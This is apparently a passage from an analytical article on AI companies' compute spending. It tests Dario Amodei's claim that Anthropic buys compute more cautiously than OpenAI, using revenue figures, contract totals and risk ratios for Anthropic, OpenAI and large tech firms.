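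Amodei did not name anyone, but The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* (2026) described the remark as a likely jab at OpenAI, which in 2025 had announced partnerships for more than 30 gigawatts of compute. Anthropic was reportedly planning at least 10 gigawatts.

Amodei said he was criticizing the lack of care, not the amounts. By his account, Anthropic spent "somewhat less than some of the other players", though its spending was still comparable to the biggest. The distinction is reasonable, since two companies can place identical orders when only one has worked out how it would pay in a bad year. But outsiders can hardly check which companies have done this, because companies rarely publish their worst-case plans. OpenAI prepared a presentation in July 2026 that projected its revenue, compute spending and cash flow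 through 2030. Nobody outside the company knows whether it also calculated what happens if revenue disappoints, and Amodei hasn't published that calculation for Anthropic either.

### Steadier customers and better margins

Amodei said Anthropic was safer than its rivals because it sells mainly to businesses and has better margins. The first reason is doubtful. Most of Anthropic's business customers pay by usage and can leave at short notice. A company on a usage-based contract can halve its bill by halving its usage, without canceling anything, while a chatbot subscriber who cuts back as much usually pays the same fee. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reported in June that some companies were already having second thoughts about their AI bills and looking at cheaper models, which could make the focus on businesses a "double-edged sword". Anthropic's revenue has grown in every quarter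 since, so nobody has yet seen how its customers behave in a slump.

The second reason has better support. Kahn reported that Anthropic's first-half revenue rose 1,300% from a year earlier, to $16.28 billion, while the cost of serving customers rose only 135%, to $2.4 billion. These figures imply that Anthropic spent about $1.0 billion serving customers in the first half of 2025, on revenue of about $1.2 billion. In a year, that cost fell from 88 cents per dollar of revenue to 15 cents.

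OpenAI's total costs in 2025 came to about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, compared with $1.04 at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's ratio may have improved since 2025.

But a good margin doesn't protect a company that has already committed to buying compute. If competition halved Anthropic's prices and customers sent the same number of requests, serving them would still cost only about 30 cents per dollar of revenue, but Anthropic would have half the revenue and the same bills from Google and Amazon. By the third quarter, Anthropic's statement that it makes more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing was no longer true.

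### The case for buying more

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had defended large compute orders in a post on X in November 2025, before Amodei spoke to Patel. He put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. He argued that OpenAI was more likely to have too little compute than too much, and that having too little was the more serious danger. He suggested that the company might sell spare capacity to others, and wrote that if OpenAI got this wrong and couldn't fix it, it should be allowed to fail.

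Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, reported in January 2026 that the company's compute had grown from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, while its run-rate revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Revenue was close to $10 billion per gigawatt in each of those years, and Friar believed that more compute would have brought in customers faster. If she is right, a company that buys compute cautiously limits its own revenue, and its low forecast will come true partly because it bought less.

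The pattern would look much the same if OpenAI had bought more compute as sales rose. Anthropic's record doesn't fit a fixed ratio of revenue to compute. It finished 2025 with 1.4 gigawatts and a run-rate of about $9 billion, or about $6 billion per gigawatt. By the end of October 2026 its run-rate was $81 billion, which would be about $16 billion per gigawatt even if it already had all 5 gigawatts it expected to have that year. Better models and products apparently matter a great deal, although training better models also takes compute.

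Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the argument most bluntly. In a podcast interview in September 2025, he said it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent "a couple of hundred billion dollars", but that he saw more risk in building too slowly. If a company plans for superintelligence to arrive in five years and it arrives in three, he argued, the company will miss what he considers the most important technology of the age.

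Suppose that building early wastes $200 billion if the technology comes late, and that there is a one-in-four chance it comes early. Being unprepared then has to cost *X*, where

¼ · *X* > ¾ · $200 billion

so building early is the better bet if missing out would cost more than $600 billion. Someone who believes AI will be worth trillions could easily accept that. Amodei believes it too, but the calculation assumes that the company can lose the $200 billion and carry on. Zuckerberg noted in the same interview that OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike Meta, have to keep raising money in markets they don't control.

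### Companies with other profits

The large technology companies announced enormous spending plans in the weeks before Amodei's interview. The next table shows the plans as Ma reported them in February, though the companies may have changed them since. The 2025 figures come from the companies' annual results.

| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Revenue in 2025 | Cash from operations in 2025 |
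|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $717 billion | $140 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $185 billion | $403 billion | $165 billion |
| Meta | up to $135 billion | $201 billion | $116 billion |

All three planned to spend more than their operations had brought in the year before, which was a real risk. If AI revenue came a year late, their profits and share prices would fall, perhaps a long way. But they could still pay their bills with income from their other businesses, such as Meta's advertising and Amazon's stores.

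Anthropic's rivals could also change course more easily. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that if Meta built too much, it could slow construction while it grew into what it had. Meta can use spare chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and Amazon and Alphabet can rent theirs to other cloud customers. Anthropic can use spare chips for research, but research doesn't bring in revenue soon enough to pay for them.

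Amazon's $200 billion spending plan isn't evidence that Anthropic could safely have planned to spend as much. The comparison is also slightly circular, because Amazon and Google are building capacity partly to supply Anthropic.

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI is a closer match for Anthropic because it has no older business to fall back on. It filed confidentially for a share sale in June, according to *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026). By mid-November it had no public filing, so the available figures vary in reliability. Cape Fear Advisors took the 2025 results from press reports. The projections come from *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report on the July presentation.

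| OpenAI figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $13.07 billion | audited, reported by the press, not publicly filed |
| Operating loss in 2025 | $20.92 billion | the same |
| Net loss in 2025 | $60.4 billion | the same |
| Revenue in 2026 | about $36 billion | company projection, reported |
| Compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 | about $856 billion | company projection, reported |
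| Cash used up, 2026 to 2030 | $278 billion | company projection, reported |
| Signed compute contracts | $730.4 billion | outside count from suppliers' filings and announcements |

Most of the gap between OpenAI's operating loss and its net loss probably comes from revaluing investors' notes and shares, as at Anthropic. OpenAI paid about half of everything it spent to Microsoft, which is both a supplier and an investor.

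OpenAI seemed to cut back in February 2026, when it told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Headlines compared this with Altman's earlier figure of $1.4 trillion, but that covered eight years, or $175 billion a year, while the February figure covered five, or $120 billion a year. By July the plan was $856 billion, or $171 billion a year, which nearly reversed the apparent cut. Stan cautions that the July figure includes infrastructure and the February one may not, which could explain part of the increase. The same difference might also explain why Parekh gave OpenAI's forecast as roughly $750 billion in September.

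OpenAI's projected cash use fell from $305 billion to $278 billion between May and July even as planned spending rose, because partners are paying for much of the construction. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reported that Nvidia would support the first phase of a data center complex in Ohio with up to $105 billion. OpenAI has an agreement for about 8 gigawatts there, with the first 0.8 due by 2028. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) probably describes the same campus. Because partners are paying, OpenAI's own accounts show little of the construction cost. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reported no debt and only $46 million of capital spending in a quarter. Anthropic's accounts also show little of the construction cost, for the same reason.

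OpenAI has changed how it gets compute more than how much it wants. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* (2026) describes a move away from Stargate, its program of giant dedicated data centers, and toward leasing from cloud companies. OpenAI was still adding capacity in November, with 457 megawatts over six years from a smaller supplier, according to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026). Oracle, its largest supplier by contract value, told investors that month that it had all the funding for its current round of construction, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI therefore can't rely on Oracle running out of money to get out of that contract.

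### Anthropic from February to November

Amodei described Anthropic as the more careful buyer when its announced plans were still fairly small. Those plans included the $50 billion of American data centers, at least $30 billion of Microsoft cloud services, and a deal for Google's chips that the press valued at tens of billions.

By September, The Information had counted up to $517 billion of agreements since the previous October, covering at least 14.8 gigawatts. Parekh set this against OpenAI's $750 billion and concluded that OpenAI led on "dollars committed". But the first number is a press tally of signed deals, and the second is a forecast of spending through 2030, including compute OpenAI hadn't yet ordered. (The $518 billion in Anthropic's draft prospectus is a separate count, and the near match is a coincidence.)

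In November, AIStockWire used the same method to count both companies' signed contracts and found $730.4 billion at OpenAI and $671.5 billion at Anthropic. OpenAI's total consists of about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $42.4 billion with CoreWeave and Cerebras, and, by subtraction, $138 billion with Amazon. On this count, Anthropic, supposedly the more cautious company, had signed for 92% as much as OpenAI.

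Anthropic's revenue had also grown. The next table compares its commitments with its run-rate at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | What the total includes | Commitments | Run-rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | US data center plan and Microsoft deal only | $80 billion | $14 billion | 6 to 1 |
| September | press tally of deals | $517 billion | $65 billion | 8 to 1 |
| November | AIStockWire's compute contracts | $671.5 billion | $81 billion | 8 to 1 |
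| November | all purchases and leases in the prospectus | $900.9 billion | $81 billion | 11 to 1 |

The February ratio should be higher, because the total omits the Google deal. It would be lower if Anthropic had not signed for all of the data center plan it had announced, which is possible. The counts aren't consistent enough for the difference between six and eight to mean much. Still, Anthropic's commitments appear to have grown roughly in line with its revenue, or somewhat faster.

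Anthropic's spending plan grew more slowly than its revenue. Parekh reports that around December 2025 Anthropic told investors it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029. EconoTimes gives the payments due in the first year and those due by the end of 2030. If the later payments are spread evenly, about $334 billion is due by the end of 2029. That is nearly twice the old plan, although the newer total covers more than servers. Between the two plans, Anthropic's revenue run-rate rose eight- or ninefold.

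### Three measures of the risk

The next table compares the order Amodei rejected with Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments on three measures: total commitments relative to current yearly revenue, the yearly bill relative to that revenue, and the share of the commitments the buyer can get out of. It uses yearly revenue of $10 billion for the rejected order, $68 billion for Anthropic (its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four) and $36 billion for OpenAI.

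| Measure | The order Amodei rejected | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total against yearly revenue | 500 to 1 | 13 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Next twelve months' bill against revenue | nothing due yet | 1.04 to 1 | not published |
| Average yearly bill in later years against revenue | 100 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 4.8 to 1, from its spending plan |
| Share that is conditional or can be terminated | none in his example | 24% | at least 6% in part, terms of the rest unknown |

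The total is the most quoted measure but the least useful, because it ignores how long the buyer has to pay. A household can safely owe several times its income on a mortgage because it has decades to repay it. Half of Anthropic's commitments fall due after 2030, while the $5 trillion order ran for only five years. Even so, no plausible adjustment would close the gap between ratios of 500 to 1 and 13 to 1.

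The next year's bill is more useful for a company whose contracts have begun. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, which is slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue but about 13% less than its October run-rate. This measure doesn't work for the rejected order, because that compute would have started at the end of 2027, and a company could have signed for all $5 trillion in February 2026 and owed nothing for more than a year. The third row therefore uses the average yearly bill once the larger payments begin. For Anthropic, that is $117 billion a year between late 2027 and 2030.

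OpenAI looks more exposed on both measures for which it has figures. Its ratio of 20 to 1 excludes most data center leases, so the fair comparison is with Anthropic's narrower total of $671.5 billion, which gives a ratio of about 10 to 1. OpenAI complained in the spring that Anthropic's way of counting cloud sales inflated Anthropic's revenue by about a quarter. Reducing the revenue by that much raises Anthropic's ratio only to about 13.5 to 1. The yearly bills are less comparable, because OpenAI's figure is planned spending, and OpenAI can still drop the parts it hasn't signed for.

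The third measure could change the comparison, because AIStockWire found no published cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts. If OpenAI can cancel most of them, it is in less danger than Anthropic, which has disclosed that most of its commitments are binding. If it can't, Amodei's charge has some merit, since OpenAI would owe more than Anthropic with about half the revenue. Only a public filing is likely to show which is true.

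### Whether the rule held

The more favorable reading of 2026 is that Anthropic kept to its rule and bought more compute because it earned more. It signed its largest cloud contracts in March and April, when its revenue run-rate was reaching three times its January level. At the ratio in Amodei's simplified model, $117 billion of compute a year supports about $175 billion of revenue, which is at the lower end of the "hundreds of billions" he said he was preparing for. He had also told Patel in February that Anthropic was buying "a hell of a lot", so a large total doesn't contradict him. Mowshowitz stressed that Anthropic had spent little of the money it raised.

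On the other reading, Anthropic gave up its caution as soon as its sales allowed. It kept signing compute deals after June, when its growth slowed sharply. A steady ratio of commitments to revenue becomes riskier when growth slows. If a company has committed to spend eight times its yearly revenue and grows tenfold a year, it takes in that much money in 1.3 years. At Anthropic's growth rate between July and October, this would take 2.4 years, and with no growth it would take eight.

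Anthropic was also relying on money it didn't yet have. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level and other costs were $20 billion a year, it could meet its commitments until about the end of 2030 with the reserves from November's share sales. The $131.7 billion it held in June would have lasted only until the spring of 2029. So when it signed many of these contracts, it could survive years of flat revenue only by raising more from investors, who might have refused in that situation. It raised the money well before it needed it, but a company following the rule strictly wouldn't have counted on doing so.

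The evidence so far favors the friendlier reading. Amodei's stated rule was to be able to pay in the 10th-percentile case, and he set no limit on the total. Anthropic now meets that rule if he sees at least a 90% chance that revenue will average more than about $68 billion a year through 2030, or $88 billion if other costs average $40 billion. The lower figure seems a reasonable bet for a company whose annualized revenue is already $81 billion. The higher one requires some further growth, which an AI company could plausibly fail to achieve if prices collapsed.

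Anthropic has little room for more compute spending under this test. Suppose Amodei's bad case is that revenue stays at October's $81 billion a year, with other costs of $20 billion. Anthropic could then add about $57 billion of payments before 2031, or $13 billion a year. That would buy roughly one more gigawatt, by Amodei's estimate of compute costs. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has signed for, and OpenAI has told investors it plans to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. To come near that, Anthropic would have to raise much more money, find contracts it can leave, or assume its revenue will grow even in a bad year.
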